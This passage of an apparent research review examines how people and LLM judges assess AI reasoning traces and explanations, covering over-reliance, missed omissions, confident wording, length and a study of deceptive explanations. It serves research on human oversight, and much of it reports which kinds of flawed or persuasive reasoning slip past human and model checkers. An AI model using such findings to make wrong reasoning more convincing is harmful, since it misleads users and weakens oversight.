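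One possible explanation is that R1's reasoning was harder to follow when it was wrong, and people took this as a warning. But they rated helpfulness after making their decision, so those who had rejected an answer may have been reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. The difference between the two values of d′ is also within sampling error.

### Explanations and links on factual questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people, though not with reasoning traces. Each person answered eight difficult yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Its response might include a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers got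 the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, so each explanation was written after the answer was chosen and gave only reasons for it.

| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

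A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Comparing rows is therefore more informative than looking at the values themselves.

People accepted both right and wrong answers more often when they came with explanations. The increase was larger for right answers, but the resulting improvement in d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is within sampling error. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and Kim and colleagues found the difference between these effects statistically significant (p = 0.002).

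People also rated how well each response justified its answer. Without links, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51, so at least on average, people couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47.

People rejected more wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as it did for three of the twelve wrong answers. One explanation began by saying that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, other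 features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that written reasoning again increased over-reliance, this time in an experiment on tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw only its label made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who also saw its reasoning. The figures for crowdworkers were 75.5% and 79.7%.

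In all three experiments, people accepted more wrong answers when they saw an argument for them, although the increase in Palod and colleagues' study is within sampling error. Full traces did not have this effect in that study, possibly because a model asked to defend an answer leaves out any doubts, whereas a trace may include false starts and failed checks. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

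People can accept a model's answers at high rates without seeing any reasoning, as Kim and colleagues' answer-only condition shows. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found further evidence in five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, chosen because the model nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model, which was instructed to answer briefly, declined 6%. In a later experiment that paid people for right answers and fined them for wrong ones, the figures were 41% and 8%. Since nearly all the advice was wrong, these experiments can't show how well people separate good advice from bad.

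### Arguing both sides

The idea of showing people arguments for and against an answer goes back at least to *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The study used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but its design separates several kinds of help that later studies combine.

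GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims. People who read its one-sided explanations were right 74% of the time, about the same as those who read ten Wikipedia passages instead (73%), and they took 1.0 minutes per claim rather than 2.5. People with no help were right 59% of the time. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages and 49% for those with no help.

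Two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the model was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the model was right. On these figures, one-sided explanations lead to more correct decisions overall if the model is right more than 60% of the time.

If we count agreeing with the model's verdict as acceptance, the same averages give an estimated d′ of about 0.74 with the one-sided explanation and 0.76 with the two-sided one. So two-sided explanations made people less likely to agree with the model, but no better at telling when it was right. The gap in Palod and colleagues' study, 0.44 against 0.54, is larger but still well within sampling error, so neither experiment gives good evidence that arguing both sides helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

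Seeing a model's reasoning may not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and an example from Si and colleagues shows why. The model argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. It supported the claim by repeating that he ranks third and opposed it by saying that he ranks fifth. Someone who doesn't already know his rank can't tell which argument to believe.

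Palod and colleagues' sample explanation has a different weakness. R1's answer was right, so there was no real error to point out. The case against the answer listed mistakes someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 had made any of them.

### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. In its main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and the person can only trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path from scratch.

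Whether an explanation lets a person check an AI's answer depends on the question. If the AI is asked whether a maze can be solved, an invalid path shows that its argument fails, but not that the maze has no way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough, because the person also needs to know the distances to the other two. Checking also depends on what the person knows, since they can check a path only if they know what counts as a wall.

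On this account, faithfulness matters less for a single decision. The chain of thought for the hinted train problem in the first section is unfaithful, but a reader can still check every line of its arithmetic. A list of a large statistical model's numerical weights may be perfectly faithful without helping anyone check one prediction.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, there was no such gain. In the remaining three, the AI's recommendation and confidence score produced the same gain without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published.

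Kim and colleagues' later results mostly fit the idea that people judge answers better when they have something they can check. Links gave people a way to check an answer and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas explanations alone had no clear effect. The results for self-contradictory explanations also fit, because anyone could compare the two population figures. When Si and colleagues' participants correctly overruled a one-sided explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself.

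But a reader who can check an answer may not do so. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the model's answer was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link and 24.2% if they didn't. Since people chose whether to click, the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. Some also wrote that links made a response seem more credible, so links may affect trust even when nobody opens them.

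Palod and colleagues' traces are harder to verify. In their sample problem, R1 has to find the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The trace first uses a symmetry argument to replace this with the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, then solves that by standard methods. A reader who doesn't know the symmetry argument can't easily verify the crucial step. Yet people who said they couldn't solve such problems were about 12 points more accurate with a trace than with the answer alone. Their gain was nearly as large as that of people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. If traces helped only by letting people verify the reasoning, the first group should have gained little.

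If that gain is real, some of the help must come from something short of verification, such as noticing that the reasoning sounds confused. Fok and Weld could reply that verification is a matter of degree and that spotting an algebra mistake is a partial check. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim harder to refute, because almost any helpful explanation could then count as partly verifiable.

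In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, half of them wrong. For each claim, people chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the AI's verdict without leaving the page. A third also saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty.

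People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.0. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and d′ was between 0.97 and 1.03 in all three groups. The evidence was one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

In this experiment, explanations led people to read less of the evidence without making them any better or worse at judging the verdicts. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who had one. Warren and colleagues had no group without documents, so their experiment can't show how much of the high d′ was due to the evidence. It is also unsafe to compare their d′ directly with those from the other studies, because the claims were different and so was the choice people faced (doing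 more research is not the same as rejecting a verdict).

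## Which reasoning errors do people and models miss?

Park and colleagues planted three kinds of error in chains of thought about moral questions, then asked 800 people and six models whether the reasoning contained an error. People and models both had the most trouble with missing steps.

### Three ways to spoil a chain

Park and colleagues used 400 social situations from MORALISE, a collection of pictures with short descriptions, each labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the reasoning. Each situation came in two versions, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with the opposite.

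A model then rated how much the verdict depended on each sentence, and the researchers edited one of the important sentences. For example, a picture might show a man cutting the lock off a bicycle while a woman runs towards him. A clean chain might say that the man is cutting the lock, that the woman appears to own the bicycle, that taking someone's bicycle without permission is wrong, and that the action is therefore unacceptable.

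| Planted error | Edit | In the bicycle example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Delete an important sentence and smooth over the join | Nothing about who owns the bicycle |
| Contradiction | Reverse a sentence so that it conflicts with the rest | "The bicycle belongs to the man", in a chain that still calls this theft |
| Hallucination | Add a plausible detail that is in neither the picture nor the text | "The man has another stolen bicycle in his van" |

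Two annotators checked 120 of the edited chains. They found the intended error in 95.8% and an additional, unintended one in 3.3%.

The researchers assigned the tone separately and at random. Hedged chains used words such as "might" and "possibly", neutral ones used "likely" or "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" or "without doubt". The three versions were nearly the same length. Each participant saw only one chain, so nobody could learn from earlier examples what to look for.

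### What people missed

| Chain | Share of people reporting an error | d′ | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about three in five omissions but only about one in three contradictions and hallucinations. Here d′, calculated from the reporting rates, measures how well people distinguished chains with each kind of error from chains without errors.

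People who reported an error in a flawed chain gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean chains. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, people missed it and rated their agreement or trust at least 5. This happened in 14.5% of cases with a contradiction and 13.0% of cases with a hallucination.

These figures differ mainly because people missed more omissions. Among those who missed the error, about 45% gave a high rating for omissions, 47% for contradictions and 39% for hallucinations. An unnoticed omission was therefore no more convincing than an unnoticed contradiction. The rate for omissions is uncertain, however, because the paper's appendix gives 42% and 35% under the two kinds of verdict, which can't average to 27.5%.

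Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported an error in 40.5% of confident chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral chains, and 2.56 for hedged ones.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but some of the drop they report could be a fall in false alarms on clean chains. Their percentages appear to include clean chains, because they average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of chain and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that people also missed more real errors, but the overall percentages can't show how many.

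### What models missed

The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open-weight models. They caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations, depending on the model.

Repeating the check did little to help. In a further test, Park and colleagues ran it five times on each of 50 chains per condition. The checks caught contradictions every time and hallucinations 95.6% of the time, but omissions only 28.4% of the time. If each run had an independent 28.4% chance of catching an omission, five runs would catch about 81% of omissions at least once, but they caught only 42%. Park and colleagues describe omission detection as unstable, but these figures suggest that the model kept missing many of the same omissions, a problem that a majority vote would not fix.

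Changing the prompt helped more. Defining the three error types (omissions, contradictions and hallucinations) raised a judge's detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms (see the section on measurement). With a prompt aimed only at missing steps, the judge caught 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged half of the clean chains. It also caught only 82% of contradictions and 80% of hallucinations, compared with 98% and 99% when the prompt defined all three types.

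When asked the same question as the human participants, the judge caught 31% of omissions. The participants caught 39.4%, with fewer false alarms. They did not get definitions of the error types, so it is unknown whether definitions would have helped them as much as they helped the judge.

LLM judges also miss omissions in other kinds of text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested them on medical notes like those AI "scribes" draft from recorded consultations. The notes came in pairs that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

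Rewording the prompt did not produce usable detection in this study, even with automated optimisation. Park and colleagues' result may differ because their chains argue for a verdict, so a missing premise leaves a gap in the argument, while a medical note can omit an allergy without anything else in it looking odd.

The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems and so has a commercial interest in such methods, but the team has released its test notes, prompts and judgments for others to check.

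In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how language models grade university-level proofs, one problem was to define the dual of a plane graph. A human expert gave half marks to proofs that did not assume the graph was connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one such proof 0.9 out of 1 without mentioning the missing assumption, but GPT-5.2 Pro identified the omission.

### Why absence is harder to notice than conflict

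A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences in the chain, and a hallucination by comparing a sentence with the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the chain should have contained, which may mean reconstructing part of the argument.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, describe the same problem in answer keys written by language models. Suppose a key should list every word with a double letter on a page. A reviewer can reject a wrong entry by checking that word alone, but has to go through the whole page to find a missing one. Models reviewing such keys detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rates were 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for omissions.

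Models can miss omissions even when they have the complete text for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and had them list the missing lines. Scores reflected both how many missing lines a model found and how many lines it listed wrongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5% and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2%. Both scored about 99.5% when they had to find inserted lines instead.

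Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of their input. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss gaps because a gap contains nothing to attend to. In support of this, scores rose by an average of 35.7% when the researchers marked each place where they had removed something. The models tested are from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Marking gaps doesn't help in practice, because whoever inserts the marker must already know where the gap is.

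People have a similar difficulty noticing missing information, though for different reasons. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 people read about a school that was running out of water and recommend whether it should merge with another school. Some read arguments for both options, and others read arguments for only one. Those who read one side rated their information just as adequate as those who read both, and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 out of 100). When some of them later read the other side, their recommendations as a group became similar to those of people who had read both sides from the start.

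Some people may be better at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing medical notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. They take this as a sign that the tendency to miss omissions is specific to machine judges. But Park and colleagues found the same weakness in their human participants. The results may differ because physicians know what a medical note should contain, while someone reading an unfamiliar argument doesn't know what to look for.

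### How often do models leave steps out?

Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 look for the three kinds of error in unedited chains from the same six models. They report omissions in roughly 56–68% of the chains, which would make omissions the most common of the three as well as the hardest to catch.

This estimate is doubtful. In a later check on GPT-5.2's own chains, the judge found an error of any kind in only 19–26%, depending on how the researchers asked for the reasoning. The judge's prompt produced false alarms on 20% of clean chains, so false alarms alone could account for most of the errors in that check. Two annotators did agree with 92% of the judge's labels on a sample of chains, but the paper does not explain how such high agreement is consistent with the false-alarm rate.

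Evidence from other tasks is more convincing. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. In *seqBench* (2025), models had to plan a route through connected rooms. Llama-4 Maverick rarely invented a room, but it left out more of the necessary actions as the routes got longer.

Studies of mathematical proofs describe a similar problem. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that models attempting problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad often treated critical steps as trivial. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, but according to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), referees still complained that recent AI-written proofs explained routine steps at length and glossed over the new and interesting ones. Such a proof can look thorough even though it explains its most important step the least.

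### Is a missing step always an error?

People often leave out obvious steps. A model could write that the train leaves at 9:40, takes 95 minutes and so arrives at 11:15, and most readers would convert the minutes to hours themselves. This omission is harmless, but if the model wrote 11:25 instead, the same omission would hide the step containing the mistake.

Some of Park and colleagues' omissions may have been harmless too. In the bicycle example, anyone who saw the woman running towards the man could work out that the bicycle was probably hers. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have thought some missing steps were too obvious to mention. When their annotators disagreed about whether a chain was clean, it was usually over a borderline omission. But the sentences they removed had been rated by a model as important to the verdict, and they report that their main conclusions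 held when they excluded borderline cases.

The question's wording is also a problem, because participants had to say whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error" and could notice a missing step without counting it as either. The judge improved when its prompt defined omissions, which shows how much wording can matter. The 39.4% is therefore better read as the share of omissions that people reported as errors than as the share they noticed.

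### Does agreeing with a verdict make people careless?

People who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the system more and report fewer errors, as described in the section on measurement. Park and colleagues write at one point that people who agree are less likely to examine the reasoning. But a correlation can't show this, because finding an error could also make someone disagree. They state explicitly elsewhere that the results don't show that agreement causes inattention.

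A better test is to compare the two verdicts, since the researchers controlled which one each person saw:

| Chain | Reported an error: verdict matched label | Reported an error: verdict did not match | Trust: matched | Trust: did not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

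People reported fewer errors of every kind when the verdict matched the label, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. They were no worse at telling flawed chains from clean ones (d′). For omissions, d′ was about 1.3 with a matching verdict and 0.6 with the opposite one, and for contradictions it was 1.9 and 1.5. So people were less willing to report errors when they saw a verdict they were likely to accept.

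This comparison's differences in d′ are imprecise because each percentage comes from only about 100 people. Chains arguing for the opposite verdict may also have been weaker arguments even without a planted error. If so, some of the complaints counted in the 27% were justified.

The table also helps explain why average trust in clean chains was only 3.23, below the scale's midpoint of 4. That average combines 4.45 for matching verdicts with 1.97 for opposite ones. Even with a matching verdict, an omission lowered average trust from 4.45 to 3.72. The paper's phrase "blind trust" is therefore too strong for the average participant, who trusted sound chains modestly and flawed ones less.

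A verdict in this experiment counts as "correct" only if it matches the label chosen by MORALISE's annotators, and people can reasonably disagree with that label. This makes the results hard to apply to questions with definite answers, although what counts as a contradiction does not depend on which moral view is right.

### Finding errors in mathematics and facts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students judged chains of thought for school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten chains. One was correct, and the other nine contained different kinds of error, including a missing step. Students who read the chains as ordinary text judged 73.5% of them correctly and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time.

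Nine of every ten chains were wrong, so a student who called every chain wrong would have scored 90%. The students' score of 73.5% implies that they caught between 71% and 82% of the wrong chains, depending on how they did on the correct ones. This is only slightly better than Park and colleagues' participants did on contradictions, even though the students were at university and were checking children's arithmetic problems. The paper compares ways of displaying the chains within each type of error, but doesn't test whether missing steps were harder to find than other errors.

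People did much better in a 50-participant experiment, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). They located 95.5% of the planted errors in ordinary step-by-step chains and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean ones. But the planted errors were all wrong calculations or false premises, with no omissions. Participants also saw six versions of the reasoning for the same problem, some clean and some flawed, so they could find an error by comparing them. The number of chains may also have been small, since the percentages match 21 of 22 flawed chains and 2 of 26 clean ones.

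In all these experiments, the researchers asked people whether each chain contained an error. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, came closer to ordinary use by having people learn a subject with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. People could report a problem by pressing a button under any response. They had an online textbook and a search engine, and received a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens News, a university news site, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The errors were in chatbot responses rather than chains of thought, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, people probably catch fewer errors when they are using a chatbot for something else than when researchers ask them about every chain.

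## What makes wrong reasoning convincing to people?

People accept wrong reasoning partly because they miss its errors, and other features of the text can make it seem reliable. Researchers have run experiments that vary a model's stated certainty, the length of its explanation, and whether the explanation supports the answer. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe statements that are easy to read, but there is little direct evidence on whether this applies to chains of thought.

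### Stated certainty

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *ReFIne*) showed 68 people an AI system's answers to six factual questions, each with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning for three of the answers contained a planted flaw. It ended with a statement of certainty ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), a statement of hesitation, or neither. Each person saw each type of ending twice, once with flawed reasoning and once with unflawed reasoning.

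| Reasoning shown | Answers accepted | Trust in the answer (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Statement of hesitation | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Correct | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

The wording of one sentence changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, more than the 8 points between correct and flawed reasoning.

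However, accepting flawed reasoning was not necessarily a mistake, because reasoning with a false step can still reach the right answer, as the lucky train chain in the first section did. In the paper's example, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers No. The flawed reasoning puts Miami in California, then says that it lies on the Atlantic and so is not on the West Coast.

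The one answer shown for each question was probably correct. Sun and colleagues took the questions from a public dataset with known answers, and wrote a correct and a flawed argument for each answer they showed. But they don't state that every answer was right, and they don't list the questions.

If every answer in the experiment was right, the 86% is the rate at which people accepted right answers, and d′ (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) can't be calculated. The statement of certainty would even have made people more accurate, because it led them to accept more right answers. The experiment would then show that stated certainty makes people more likely to accept an answer, but not that it leads them to accept wrong ones.

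Sun and colleagues asked people whether they thought the reasoning was correct but don't report their answers, so it is unclear how many noticed the flaws. They also don't report acceptance for each of the six combinations, so it is unclear how people responded when flawed reasoning ended with a statement of certainty. In their discussion, they write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did, but they had no group without reasoning.

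### Longer explanations

The best-known evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In its main experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o (GPT-4o mini, according to the methods section), all long out of date. The explanations were post hoc, written after the model had chosen its answer.

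The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers called the mismatch "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

They measured this mismatch in two ways. Calibration error is the difference between confidence and accuracy. If someone gives ten answers an 80% chance of being correct and five are, the error is 0.30. When confidence varies, the researchers group answers with similar confidence and average the errors:

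calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

For discrimination, they used the area under the curve (see the section on measurement), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, so someone who gave every answer a 55% chance of being right would have almost no calibration error but would not discriminate at all.

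| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
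| People, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between the first two rows of each block. People given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, their discrimination was equivalent to a d′ of about 0.3, compared with almost 1.0 for the model's internal confidence.

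Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length by having the models write long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and short ones (24 to 34 words). A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence than if they did not (a Bayes factor of 25). For short explanations against none, the Bayes factor was over 100. But long explanations did not make people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

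Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people used length as a shallow cue, but the long explanations also differed in content. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. The short, confident explanation wrongly says that velocity is conserved in collisions, while the long one correctly says that total momentum is conserved. A reader who preferred the long version might have done so because its physics was better. To isolate length, an experimenter would have to add words without adding reasons.

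In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to make hiring decisions with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one argument for the recommendation, and a third saw that argument followed by two more for the same recommendation. In the second half of the task, people also received a personality score for each candidate and were told that the AI did not have it.

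| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, person has extra information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| One argument | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Three arguments | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Adding two more arguments made almost no difference. In both studies, the evidence that some reasoning raises agreement or confidence is stronger than the evidence that more reasoning raises it further.

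Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads people to neglect information that the AI lacks. The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but by 15.0 points among those who saw three arguments. This difference may be partly because people who saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate before they got the score. Still, they agreed with the AI more often even when they knew it lacked important information.

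Outside experiments, long answers often have other features that affect trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support the answer, and notes that real conversations mix many such cues. People who prefer long answers in everyday use could therefore be responding to the sources or detail rather than the length.

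### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated certainty can help people if it is accurate. In Steyvers and colleagues' length experiment, the explanations also expressed low, medium or high confidence, and people's estimates rose with each level of confidence for all three models.

The researchers then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence (the "wording matched" rows in the table above). In these judgments, people's estimates were better calibrated, and discrimination improved for every model.

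No participant used a system that adjusted its wording this way. The researchers also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to get good results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the benefit. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.649 across all the boundaries they tried, which is lower than the 0.694 in the table but better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

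Some of the changes in wording also changed the reasoning. For the cart question, the short explanation that expressed low confidence endorsed a different answer at the end. In another experiment with 81 people, the researchers avoided most of this problem by having models rewrite their ordinary explanations to sound either more or less confident. The results were similar, so the benefit does not seem to depend on changes to the argument.

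On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not make these answers more accurate. When people rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time. People may know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which answer is right.

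### Why didn't confident wording raise trust in every study?

In the moral-reasoning experiment described in the previous section, Park and colleagues found that confident wording led people to report fewer errors but had no clear effect on agreement or trust. This seems to conflict with the other two studies, but they expressed confidence differently:

| | Sun and colleagues | Steyvers and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
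|---|---|---|---|
| How the text expressed confidence | A final sentence about the model's own certainty | An opening such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", sometimes with further doubts | Words such as "definitely" or "possibly" within the reasoning |
| What each person saw | All three levels of confidence | All three levels of confidence | One level, in one chain |
| Subject | Facts | Exam questions and trivia | Moral judgments |
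| Main ratings | Acceptance and trust | Probability that the answer is correct | Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why Sun and colleagues found a larger effect of expressed confidence than Park and colleagues did. In Sun and colleagues' study, trust in the AI system averaged 3.95 out of 5 with a statement of certainty and 3.55 with a statement of hesitation. An effect of similar size relative to the spread of ratings would be a little over half a point on Park and colleagues' seven-point scale. Their study found a difference of 0.14 between confident and hedged wording, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4.

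One possible reason is that "I am not sure about my reasoning" is a direct warning that the answer may be wrong, while "This is possibly unacceptable" could be a cautious way of describing a moral problem. People may also notice the model's confidence more when they can compare several responses, because someone who sees a single chain can't tell whether its tone is unusual for that model.

How convincing wrong reasoning is probably also depends on the subject. People often have their own view on whether an action is wrong, and in Park and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust closely followed their agreement with the verdict. On an unfamiliar exam question, people have less to judge by besides the model's explanation.

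These studies differ in all three ways, so they can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by adding explicit statements of certainty to Park and colleagues' chains and showing some people one chain and others several. The results suggest that explicit statements of certainty affect trust when people judge several factual answers, but they don't show that confident phrasing has the same effect in every setting.

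### Explanations that seem to support the answer

The studies above provide little evidence on whether an argument for a false claim makes people believe it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI verdict and could change the rating. About half the people saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation of it. Half of the explanations argued for the wrong verdict.

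GPT-3 was not trying to deceive anyone when it wrote the explanations that the researchers call deceptive. They had it complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for both true and false headlines, then selected explanations from the results.

Adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression table gives these average ratings after people saw the AI's verdict:

| Headline | AI's verdict | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
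|---|---|---|---|
| False | Right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | Right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

A wrong verdict alone caused most of the shift toward wrong beliefs. Compared with a right verdict, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved ratings about 0.25 further in the wrong direction. The paper's coefficient of −0.72 for the further fall in belief in true headlines is only one of several terms that make up the total change.

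When people saw only wrong verdicts, they rated true headlines slightly more believable than false ones on average, but the additional effect of explanations was still enough to make the false ones rate higher. Explanations of right verdicts slightly widened the gap in favor of true headlines.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People changed their ratings by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. But the deceptive explanations may have produced larger changes because they more often contradicted what people already believed, even if they were no better as arguments. For example, someone who already thinks a headline is false can't lower their rating much further after reading an honest explanation of why it is false.

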